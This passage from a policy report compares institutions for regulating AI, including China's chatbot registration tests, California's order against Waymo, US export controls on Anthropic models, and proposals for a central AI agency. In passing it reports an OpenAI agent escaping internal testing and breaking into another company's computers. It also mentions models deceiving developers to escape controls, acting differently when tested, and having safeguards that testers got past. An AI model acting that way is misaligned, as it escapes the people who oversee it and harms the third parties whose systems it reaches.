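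AESIA is less independent than its name and separate legal identity make it look. It is attached to the ministry for digital transformation, and its president is the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, who is also responsible for spreading the use of AI in Spain. A director manages the daily work. Spain has therefore given supervision and promotion separate staff under the same senior official. The separate staffing protects the supervisors' budget from day-to-day competition with grant programmes, but it would do little to protect an investigation that embarrassed the ministry.

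The agency is also small. Early plans were for about 80 staff, though that is more than the AI Office's two enforcement units have combined. It was placed in A Coruña under a policy of moving public bodies out of Madrid. The location may help the region, but it probably makes it harder to recruit specialists who already have jobs in Madrid or Barcelona.

Most of AESIA's early output was guidance. Spain chose 12 high-risk systems for a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out the rules with officials' help. In December 2025 the agency published 16 guides based on lessons from the sandbox. It has issued no known fines. In March 2025 the cabinet approved a draft law setting out Spanish penalties under the Act, but it was still a draft at the end of the year.

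The omnibus then postponed much of the agency's work. Spain created the agency mainly to supervise high-risk systems, but most of those duties now start in December 2027, more than four years after the government approved its statute. Setting it up early did give Spain time to train staff and advise companies.

Even Spain divides AI enforcement among several bodies. The draft law would leave many biometric systems to the data protection agency, courts' use of AI to the judges' governing council, and financial uses to the financial regulators. AESIA would cover most of the rest.

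### How China registers AI services

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can keep a chatbot off the market until it passes a review, a power the European AI Office lacks. The CAC is both the state's internet regulator and the office of a Communist Party commission, so it has legal authority and direct access to the country's leaders.

China's main rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in the country. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include most general chatbots, are also subject to review. The company first tests its own service and writes a safety assessment, then applies to the provincial branch of the CAC. The branch tries out the model and passes the application to the national office for a final decision. A company that builds a product on an already registered model usually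 goes through a simpler local procedure.

A technical document from February 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard, shows what the company tests for.

| Test | Minimum size of the question bank | Passing result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers to questions across 31 listed risks | 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 95% refused |
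| Questions the model should answer | 500 | At most 5% refused |

The 31 risks include undermining state power, discrimination, stealing trade secrets and violating privacy. The last test is sensible because, without it, a model could easily pass by refusing every political question. It covers subjects such as China's political system and history.

The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, so its review is a routine stage in launching a Chinese chatbot, and it affects what developers do. The CAC has made more visible progress towards its goal than any other AI body described so far, but that goal is mostly political control of what people read.

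### Content control and catastrophic risk

A test that allows 5% or 10% of answers to be bad makes some sense for content, because if a chatbot occasionally says something the government dislikes, officials can order the company to fix it. Catastrophic risk is different because one good answer about making a pathogen might be enough to cause harm. If a model refuses dangerous requests 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting an answer.

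The rules also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so an agent that escaped during internal testing, as OpenAI's did, would fall outside the registration system. The EU's law is very different but has a similar gap. Reviewing a chatbot also does little about models that anyone can download, since a user abroad can run the model without the filters that the company added for its Chinese service.

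Foreign tests suggest that registration does not produce strong safeguards against misuse. Moonshot and Z.ai both run registered chatbots in China, but testers found weak safeguards on their Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 models. Both tests covered the underlying models, so they don't show how the registered services would have behaved.

The two aims overlap somewhat. Filters that catch banned political content can also catch instructions for making explosives, and officials who review hundreds of services learn how those services work. China has also paid more attention to catastrophic risk over time. The 2024 document told developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these. A governance framework published under the CAC's guidance in September 2025 discussed loss of control at greater length, again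 without binding requirements.

### What a Chinese AI law might change

On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The Chinese news outlet ifeng reported the announcement in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*.

The phrase "whole life cycle" could be important, because standards that covered training and internal testing would apply to the period that the CAC's rules now leave out. Legislation could also make the system more durable. The 2023 rules are interim measures issued by the CAC and six other agencies, including the planning agency, and can create only small fines of their own. A law passed by the national legislature could set larger penalties and decide which agency is responsible for dangerous capabilities.

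There are two reasons not to expect much until a draft appears. The government put a general AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out of the 2025 plan and continued with narrower rules, such as one requiring labels on AI-generated content. "Safety standards" could also mean more of the existing content tests, because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and officials also use it for political stability.

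Which agency would enforce a new law is just as uncertain. The planning agency that made the announcement also leads China's campaign to spread AI through the economy. The CAC has the most experience of reviewing models, but it has reviewed them for forbidden speech. Neither is an obvious place for engineers testing whether a model can escape its developer's control, so the law might have to create a technical body or give an existing research institute much more authority.

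## Sectoral regulators using existing powers

A government can also leave AI to its existing sectoral regulators instead of creating a new authority. For example, the agency that licenses cars also licenses driverless ones. This is the most common arrangement in the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped.

An established regulator has advantages that a new body may need years to build. Courts have often already interpreted the statutes that give it its powers, and many companies need its licence to stay in business. Its staff also know how people get hurt in their field. For example, a road safety official can recognise that a car driving into a construction site is dangerous without understanding the neural network that controls it.

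### California's order against Waymo

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a widely shared video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down.

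On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering work zones with people and equipment in them. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures.

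Under rules adopted only in April 2026, the California DMV could restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The department could therefore close the freeways to Waymo and leave the city streets open, rather than suspend the company's permit. It had used that harsher option in 2023 against another robotaxi company, Cruise, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise lost its permits for commercial service and for testing without a human operator, according to a California State Assembly document.

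A draft of those rules (California DMV, 2025) shows how the department could act so fast. Suspending a permit normally requires 30 days' written notice, but the department could restrict one immediately if it found an imminent hazard. The company could then request a hearing, which the department would have to hold within 21 days, and the restriction would stay in force until then. The department revised the draft again in early 2026 (California DMV, *Final Statement of Reasons*), so the final procedure may differ in detail. The "imminent hazard" wording suggests the department used this provision against Waymo.

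Waymo said that the incident on Highway 101 had caused no collisions or injuries and that it was working with officials to resume service. It also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix and Miami, to "evaluate our performance", according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The order therefore affected service in states where the California department has no authority.

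Waymo's overall safety record is good. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. But the human figures exclude freeways, so the comparison is weak evidence about safety on the roads in dispute.

Independent evidence supports this. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by a safety institute funded by American insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It excluded minor incidents that a human driver would not have reported to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

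The order could be right even if Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on average, because a car can be safer at almost everything and still be dangerous to people repairing a road at night. Waymo had also already had six months to fix this fault. However, some passengers will take the freeway with a human driver instead, and if Waymo's cars are safer there too, the restriction could cause a few crashes. Nobody has published the data needed to estimate this effect.

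The case is unusually clear evidence about institutional form because the regulator issued an order within a week of learning of a specific danger, and the company changed its conduct. The department acted even though it also describes its rules as supporting the industry's growth.

The earlier intervention was less successful. Waymo paused freeway rides in May and filed a federal recall report in June that described more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. The company resumed freeway service later in the year, and the same problem came back. The department now wants proof that the cars can reliably detect work zones and emergency vehicles before it lets Waymo back on freeways. Whether the department has engineers who can judge that proof matters more than how quickly it acted in November.

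The department also has the advantage that cars drive in public, where anyone with a phone can film them. If an AI agent misbehaves inside a company's test environment, nobody outside the company sees it. Even for cars, the insurers' institute found that the federal reporting system doesn't require companies to disclose how many miles their cars drive, so researchers can't calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors. California's new rules do require mileage data.

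### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

The US Commerce Department also used binding powers under an older law when it withdrew Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, but that law was much less suited to the problem. The department controls exports of sensitive technology. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for exports that would not normally require one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the requirement covered giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

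Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic disabled both models late that evening. The company cut off American customers too, presumably because it could not quickly check everyone's nationality.

The government didn't publish the letter, but the evidence for it is strong. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent it. Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026) reports that Reuters obtained a copy, in which Lutnick cited the risk of misuse by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia.

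Anthropic gave a different account of the dispute, saying that the government was worried about ways to get past the models' safeguards, and that the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. The two accounts are compatible, because a foreign intelligence officer would want to get past the safeguards, but they imply different remedies. Anthropic could repair the safeguards if they were the problem, but better safeguards might not be enough if the problem was what a foreign government could do with the models.

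Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but never on this scale. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the directive an unprecedented use of export law. It is doubtful whether the act covers a customer who only types questions into a model, since the customer doesn't receive the model itself. The controls ended before any court had to decide the question.

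About two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, Tech Policy Press reported. The licence requirement for both models lasted 18 days. He removed it on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

| | Waymo order | Anthropic letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | California's vehicle department | US Commerce Department |
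| What it restricted | Driverless trips on California freeways | Access to two models by any foreign national |
| Official reason | Cars repeatedly entered work zones | Foreign military intelligence might use the models |
| Publication | Six days after it took effect | The government kept the letter private |
| Condition for lifting | Proof that the cars respond properly to road hazards | No public standard |
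| Duration | From 11 November, with no end date | 12 to 30 June |

The letter shows that an older authority can stop a frontier model within hours, which no safety institute can do. It is much weaker evidence that anyone became safer. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Neither side published a list of what had changed, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic repaired a dangerous flaw or officials simply became less worried.

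Export law also uses nationality as a stand-in for danger. The letter would have stopped a Canadian doctor from using Mythos but not an American criminal. A law written for AI models could have required Anthropic to fix a specific weakness by a set date, closer to what California did with Waymo.

The secrecy made it hard to rule out a political motive. Just Security notes that other companies' models faced no such order, and that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. The 2018 act also exempts most export decisions from the court review that federal agencies ordinarily face, so a company that suspects unfair treatment has few ways to prove it. The Commerce Department exists largely to help American business, yet it was ready to shut down one of the country's leading AI products. That is weak evidence that promoting business doesn't weaken safety, because the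 company was already in dispute with the administration.

### Medical software in the United States

The record is longer in medicine, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by mid-2025, many of them programs that help radiologists read scans. A manufacturer usually has to show only that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. This route is quick because it often requires no new clinical trial.

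In a 2025 study in JAMA Health Forum, Lee and colleagues examined 950 such devices and found that 60 of them, about 6%, had been recalled after authorization, for a total of 182 recalls. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, and most of the recalled devices lacked clinical validation.

Recalls are an ambiguous measure of a regulator's work. They show that the system catches faults after a product goes on sale, and a software recall often means that the manufacturer issues a correction while hospitals keep using the product. But a proper trial could often have found the faults that appear within months. The record suggests that the FDA is better at getting problems fixed than at keeping faulty software off the market.

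The FDA has also needed some new law. Software changes more often than a pacemaker, and a manufacturer that had to seek permission for every update might put off useful ones. In 2022 Congress let the agency approve planned changes in advance. The manufacturer states what it will change and how it will test the result and, once the plan is approved, can make those changes without a new application. With the legislature's help, an existing regulator can adapt to AI in this way without giving up the rest of its system.

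### What falls between sectors

The FDA's authority depends on what a manufacturer says its product is for. A program sold to detect strokes is a medical device, but a general-purpose chatbot usually isn't, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the service was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Such a statement helps keep a product outside the FDA's rules.

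The same gap appears wherever companies build on a frontier model. If a bank, a hospital and an employer all use a model with the same hidden fault, three regulators may each investigate a separate failure. Each can tell the organization it supervises to stop using the model, but none can tell the developer to fix it. Sectoral regulation therefore works well for controlling how AI is used, but poorly for dangers that exist before anyone has chosen a use, such as a model's ability to attack computer networks.

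Since 2023 the UK Treasury has been able to designate an important supplier to the financial system as a "critical third party", which lets financial regulators supervise it directly. This could apply to an AI company, but the Treasury had not designated any supplier when the House of Commons Treasury Committee reported on AI in January 2026. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of financial firms said they used AI, and 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used.

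Other uses have no obvious regulator. Britain has no single authority for recruitment, so an applicant rejected by a biased program may have to choose between the data protection regulator, the equality regulator and an employment tribunal. None of them routinely inspects recruitment software.

Rules can also make competing demands. Britain's online safety law pushes websites to find out which users are children, while its data protection law requires them to collect as little personal information as possible. A company can usually satisfy both by choosing an age check that keeps very little data. Companies can work this out much more easily if the two regulators first agree on their advice. Otherwise, a small company may not be able to afford lawyers to reconcile it.

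### Britain's principles and its regulators

Britain has relied on existing regulators more deliberately than most countries. In March 2023 the government asked them to apply five principles to AI:

- safety, security and robustness
- transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- the ability to contest a decision and get redress

The principles have no legal force of their own. A regulator can act on unfair AI only if a law it already enforces prohibits the unfairness. The government said it might later require regulators to take the principles into account, but it had not legislated when it lost office in July 2024.

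In February 2024 the UK government asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI and promised £10 million to improve their skills. Split equally among a dozen regulators, this would have given each about £830,000, enough to employ perhaps eight specialists for a year. The Commons science committee called the sum clearly insufficient.

The plans showed that the regulators had very unequal resources. Ofcom, which regulates broadcasting, telecoms and online safety, reported having about 60 AI experts. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which has to deal with AI discrimination across the whole economy, had a total annual budget of £17.1 million, which had not risen since 2016. The same principles applied to both regulators, but Ofcom was far better able to act on them. The AI Security Institute's funding of £66 million a year is almost four times the Commission's budget.

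Ofcom also has strong powers, including fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. On 5 January 2026 it contacted X about the sexualized images that X's chatbot, Grok, was producing, and gave the company four days to explain itself. It opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and X restricted the image feature within days. Japan and other governments had also pressed X, but Ofcom was one of the few authorities that could threaten a serious fine.

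The case also exposed a gap in the Online Safety Act, which Parliament passed in 2023. The act covers search engines, pornography sites and services where users share content with each other. Ofcom could therefore investigate images people posted on X, but had much less power over images they made privately with the separate Grok app. In February the government promised to bring all chatbots under the act.

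The AI Security Institute advises Ofcom, which gives the regulator access to people it would struggle to hire. Ofcom can demand information and impose fines, but it sees few models before release. Developers might, however, share fewer unreleased models with the institute if they expected its findings to reach a body that could fine them.

Ofcom, the data protection regulator and the Competition and Markets Authority formed the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020 to coordinate their work. The Financial Conduct Authority joined a year later. The forum has a small staff and no legal powers, so it can't overrule a member or force members to settle a dispute. It has produced joint research, and its members have published joint statements on problems such as the conflict between online safety and privacy.

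The forum's most practical experiment was the AI and Digital Hub, a one-year pilot that began in April 2024 with £2 million of government money. A company whose question involved at least two of the forum's members could ask it once and get a joint answer. The answers were informal, and a regulator could still take action later. This is useful to a start-up that can't tell which rules apply. But the forum has only four members, and the regulators of medicines, workplace safety and road vehicles aren't among them. A company building an AI system for ambulances would have to get much of its advice elsewhere.

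Leaving AI to existing regulators doesn't separate safety from promotion either. Parliament gave the Financial Conduct Authority a secondary objective of supporting growth and competitiveness in 2023. Ofcom has had a general duty to consider economic growth since 2024, and a 2025 law requires the data protection regulator to consider innovation and competition. These duties are milder than the US Atomic Energy Commission's old task of building up a nuclear industry, because safety or consumer protection remains the regulators' main job. But they still give companies another argument against a costly decision.

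Ministers can also put pressure on regulators by replacing their leaders. In January 2025 the government replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, Marcus Bokkerink, because it wanted more emphasis on growth. The interim chair, Doug Gurr, had run Amazon's British business. The authority's statutory footing and its own enforcement powers did not protect its chair. The change affected competition policy more than safety, but the leaders of other regulators will have noticed it.

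### Frontier-model laws in three American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws specifically about frontier models. According to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative think tank AEI, all three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California and New York gave the work to existing agencies, which have to oversee a technology outside their usual fields.

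California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which normally handles wildfires and earthquakes. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty.

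An emergency office can receive a report at any hour and alert other agencies, which is valuable if a model has helped someone release a pathogen. It has much less experience judging whether a developer's safety tests were adequate. The law doesn't give it a team to test models or the power to stop a model's release.

The definition of a critical incident is also narrow. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape its controls can count even if nobody gets hurt, but only if this increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer might therefore not have to report an agent that escapes during testing and breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did in the summer of 2026.

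New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and sets up an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Since 2017, the department has set the same deadline for financial companies to report cyber incidents, so it already knows how to process urgent reports and pursue companies that file late. The new office can write detailed rules and charge developers for its costs, so its budget won't depend entirely on legislators' interest in AI, although it will depend on a handful of companies.

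New York probably has the better design for routine supervision, because its department is used to examining reluctant companies. California's advantage is that most of the leading American developers have their headquarters there, so officials in Illinois or New York who want to question engineers will usually be dealing with people in San Francisco.

| | California | New York |
| --- | --- | --- |
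| Receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Goes to court | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Source of money | The state budget | Charges on large developers |

The penalties are small in both states. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of revenue, far below the EU's limit of 3%. The embarrassment of a published violation might hurt a company more than the fine. The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul had that ban removed in negotiations before she signed the law.

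AEI calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A state that required a particular safety test in 2025 might now be enforcing an obsolete one. But the approach works only if someone can tell whether a company has kept its promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied it and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. To resolve a dispute like that, the attorney general's lawyers would need engineers who understand both the model and the framework.

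## One AI agency or many: the arguments

In most of the cases so far, one body understood the models and another had the power to act. The British institute can test a model but can't delay its launch. California's attorney general has the power to sue a developer, but would first need to find engineers. An obvious remedy is a single AI agency with both the experts and the powers.

A government doesn't have to give every job to one agency, though. Testing models, writing rules, approving releases, ordering shutdowns and imposing fines are separate jobs, and the arguments for centralizing them are much stronger for some than for others.

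### Four premises and their weak points

The case for a single agency rests on four premises:

1. Few people can test a frontier model well, and they get more done in one team than scattered across several.
2. People use general-purpose models in every sector, so no sectoral regulator can see or control the whole risk.
3. Developers need one counterpart in government, with one set of demands.
4. A body that is solely responsible for AI can't pass the blame to another.

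Experts are scarce. If Britain spread its institute's hundred or so technical staff evenly over a dozen regulators, each would get about eight, and none could build anything like the Zero Energy range. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, make the same point about international organisations, which would each have to compete with everyone else for machine-learning specialists.

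A government that pools its experts in one team depends on that team's habits. If the team never thinks to check whether a model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test, nobody else will check either. The shortage of experts is also a reason to have one testing laboratory, but not the single agency that advocates want, because the laboratory doesn't need to be the office that issues fines. A government can pool its testers and still let several regulators use their findings, as Britain does when its institute advises Ofcom.

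The point about sectors seems to me the best of the four. When a bank, a hospital and an employer all rely on a model with the same hidden fault, somebody has to be able to order the developer to fix it. But a central agency would know little about banks or hospitals. Its engineers could measure how often a model misreads a scan, but a medical regulator is more likely to know whether a tired radiologist would catch the error. So this point supports having one authority for the models themselves, but it gives no reason to move the regulation of driverless cars out of California's vehicle department.

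Some people reply that AI is too varied for one body to oversee. Cihon and colleagues answer that many countries have environment ministries, although nobody can say exactly where the environment begins and ends. Their answer is fair, at least for an agency that covers only frontier models.

An American developer with a new model in the summer of 2026 might have dealt with the testing centre, the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and, in some cases, the export control office. A single office would be simpler for the developer, but it would also be easier for lobbyists, or a president who wants a particular answer, to influence. If the testing centre had held every federal power over AI that summer, the officials who reportedly told it to stop publishing would also have had a say over approvals and fines.

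Spreading power across several agencies doesn't always protect against lobbying. Cihon and colleagues note that having many parallel institutions can favour the powerful, who have the resources to send someone to every meeting. A consumer group with three staff can't lobby ten agencies at once, as a large AI company can. A single agency could therefore help the weaker side to be heard, provided it has to listen to both.

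The premise about blame holds only if somebody finds out about the failure. A single agency would hold most of the evidence of its own mistakes, and a rival agency is one of the few bodies with both the access and the motive to expose them. An agency is also more likely to be blamed for approving a dangerous model than for delaying a useful one by a year, because the people who would have benefited from the useful model don't know it. Critics of the FDA have made this complaint about new drugs for decades. Under a government that badly wants growth, however, the agency could be blamed for every delay.

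### What a second reviewer adds

The classic defence of overlapping agencies is the political scientist Martin Landau's *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). Landau argued that reformers who merge agencies to save money may be removing useful backups. He began with an emergency landing he had been through as a passenger. Something had gone wrong with the plane's rudder, and the pilot told him that other parts of the aircraft had made up for it. A system can be much more reliable than any of its components, as long as the components don't fail together.

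Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of the faults in AI models. If a second reviewer is equally good and its mistakes are independent of the first's, both will miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of faults. But if both use the same test data from the developer, and the faults they miss are the ones that don't show up in that data, they miss the same 20% and the second reviewer adds nothing.

| Arrangement | Faults that nobody catches |
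| --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 20% |
| Two independent reviewers | 4% |
| Two reviewers, with half of each one's misses due to gaps in shared data | 11% |
| Two reviewers, with all of their misses due to gaps in shared data | 20% |
| Two independent reviewers who each relax and miss 45% | 20% |

Real AI reviewers are probably somewhere in the middle of this table. They examine the same model, the same company gives them access, and several national institutes run their tests on the same British software. The joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3, for example, was closer to one review than two. A government that wants two independent reviews has to pay for separate tests and, ideally, separate sources of information, such as reports from users or company staff.

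The 4% figure also depends on either reviewer being able to block a release alone. But reviewers sometimes object to safe models too. If each wrongly objects to 10% of safe models, and their mistakes are independent, a rule that lets either one block a release will hold up 19% of safe models. A rule that requires both to object will hold up only 1% of them, but it will let through 36% of faulty models, compared with 20% for a single reviewer. Larry Heimann, another political scientist, distinguished between these two kinds of rule in a 1993 study of NASA and the Challenger disaster. Requiring two agencies to agree before either can act is therefore a poor safeguard, even if both agencies are excellent.

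Officials also differ from rudders in that they know about each other. Michael Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) models agencies that care about the result but find the work costly, and so may leave it to someone else. If having a second reviewer tempts each agency to let its miss rate rise from 20% to 45%, as in the last row of the table, the country pays for two agencies that together are only about as reliable as one agency with a 20% miss rate.

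Ting finds that giving several agencies the same job helps a politician most when none of them shares the politician's goals. It helps less when even one does, because the others can leave the job to that one, and several agencies may then do worse than one would alone. For AI, this implies that a legislature that cares about safety gains more from adding a second department when both mainly want growth than from adding a second body alongside a committed safety institute.

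In Ting's model, overlap can also be unnecessary when the politician can take the job away from a disappointing agency. Establishing an agency by statute weakens that threat, because the law that protects a good agency from a hostile minister also protects a lazy one. A legislature that makes an AI agency hard to abolish therefore has more reason to keep a second one.

### Ball's chokepoint

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) opposes a central regulator for frontier AI, calling one "suboptimal for reasons of both practicality and political economy". On political grounds, he worries that the regulator would become a legal chokepoint. If every developer needed one office's permission, anyone who wanted something from developers could put pressure on that office. This might be a president with a grudge against a company, a profession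 that fears for its jobs, or an established developer that wants to slow down a new one.

The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 make this worry plausible, but the government imposed them without a central AI regulator. A country that declines to create an AI agency may still have a chokepoint, possibly one with fewer published rules and weaker rights of appeal than an AI law would provide.

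Ball's practical worry is that laws covering models above some threshold of size or cost quickly go out of date. Today's frontier model is ordinary a few years later, and the law then applies to small firms that can't afford to comply. Thresholds can also miss the models that matter. Several did not account for "reasoning" models, which get much of their ability from a further stage of training after the main one. Ball would regulate companies instead of models. The rules would cover how a frontier company does research and everything it builds, including models for internal use.

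Government would authorize and oversee several private bodies that regulate AI developers. A developer could choose to join one, which would certify that the developer meets a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would get protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. For example, if a fraudster used a certified company's model to empty a pension fund, the pensioners could sue the fraudster but probably not the company.

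This design would cover incidents that the laws described earlier may miss. An agent's escape during an internal test, like the one at OpenAI in July 2026, falls under a company's research practices, whatever the status of the model. But the design would cover only the companies that join. Helpfully, those with the most to fear from lawsuits have the strongest reason to join, but once they do, they no longer face liability for carelessness about misuse. Preventing that carelessness then depends on the certifier, and victims suffer the harm if the certifier is lax. Ball includes safeguards against private bodies competing to be lenient, and a government office would have to enforce them.

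### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, would also use private regulators, but would require companies to buy the services of a licensed one. A government would decide on the outcome it wants, such as a reasonably low accident rate for driverless cars. It would then license private firms that can show they achieve it, and audit them afterwards. Several regulators would compete, and some would work across borders with a licence from each government concerned.

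Hadfield and Clark first published the idea in December 2019, before most of the bodies in this report existed. They argued that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, but that leaving the details to industry standards lets private companies make choices about values that voters should control. Under their proposal, elected governments choose the outcome and private firms work out how to reach it.

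A private regulator could pay engineers far more than a government can, so the design is a serious answer to the shortage of experts. Its weakness is that the regulator's customers are the companies it regulates. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bad securities. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government's audits to prevent this.

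Those audits should work well for outcomes that a government can count. The proposal's examples include fraudulent transactions and car accidents, and a regulator that tolerates too many of either will soon look bad. Catastrophes are too rare to be a useful measure of performance, so a government would have to judge private regulators by the quality of their tests, which would require the same scarce experts. I therefore expect the idea to suit hiring software better than frontier models.

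Hadfield and Clark don't think regulatory markets will work in all circumstances. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of the customers, and that is a reason to check their argument but not to dismiss it.

### What international bodies suggest

Cihon and colleagues asked whether the world needs one central organisation for AI, and looked for lessons in the history of trade, climate and other treaties. Because they studied international governance, only some of their answers apply to a national agency.

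They cite political power and efficiency as arguments for centralisation. Separate bodies can work against each other for years without anyone having the authority to stop it. For instance, the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged industry to switch to chemicals called HFCs, which are potent greenhouse gases and so created a problem for the climate treaties. A later amendment began to fix this. A national government could easily make a similar mistake with AI if one regulator encouraged hospitals to use a model that another had found easy to hack.

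They argue that centralised institutions are slow and brittle. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The round of trade talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to produce a 38% cut among 125 countries. This lesson applies poorly to a national agency, because a legislature can create one by majority vote, while a treaty needs the consent of every country it binds. Their warning that strict rules drive countries away also applies poorly, because a company can't opt out of American law, although it can decide where to launch a product.

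The argument about brittleness transfers much better. A central body is a single place to lobby, it may be slow to adapt when the problem changes, and if it survives but is ineffective, it can block something better. A set of smaller bodies fails completely only if all fail at once. This is Landau's argument again, and it has the same condition, that the bodies fail independently. Bodies that depend on the same companies for information might well fail together.

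Cihon and colleagues conclude that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, and that which is better depends on the details. They mention sunset clauses, which end a body's mandate unless legislators renew it, as one remedy. For a national AI agency, a sunset clause would force legislators to consider every few years whether the agency still works. It would also give the agency's opponents a regular chance to end it by letting its mandate lapse.

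### A Department of Artificial Intelligence

The proposal before Congress that would most centralize AI oversight is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. It would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and permanently ban superintelligence. Work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations would stop immediately, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The EU's strictest rules for models apply at about the same threshold, but they require documentation rather than a halt.

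After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would need to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would also monitor frontier systems throughout their lifecycle and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the plan, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

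The pause would end only when the department is fully staffed and has clear rules. Industry usually has no interest in funding a safety body, but this provision would give every large developer a reason to want Congress to fund the department and fill its posts quickly. However, anyone who wanted the pause to last could prolong it by leaving a few posts empty.

The objection about political control applies in full when one department has so much responsibility. The president would choose the secretary and could presumably dismiss them, like any other member of the cabinet. Trump told the United Nations that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A secretary who agreed could hand out charters freely, and no other agency would have the job of objecting. The bill provides for a board of experts, but only to give advice.

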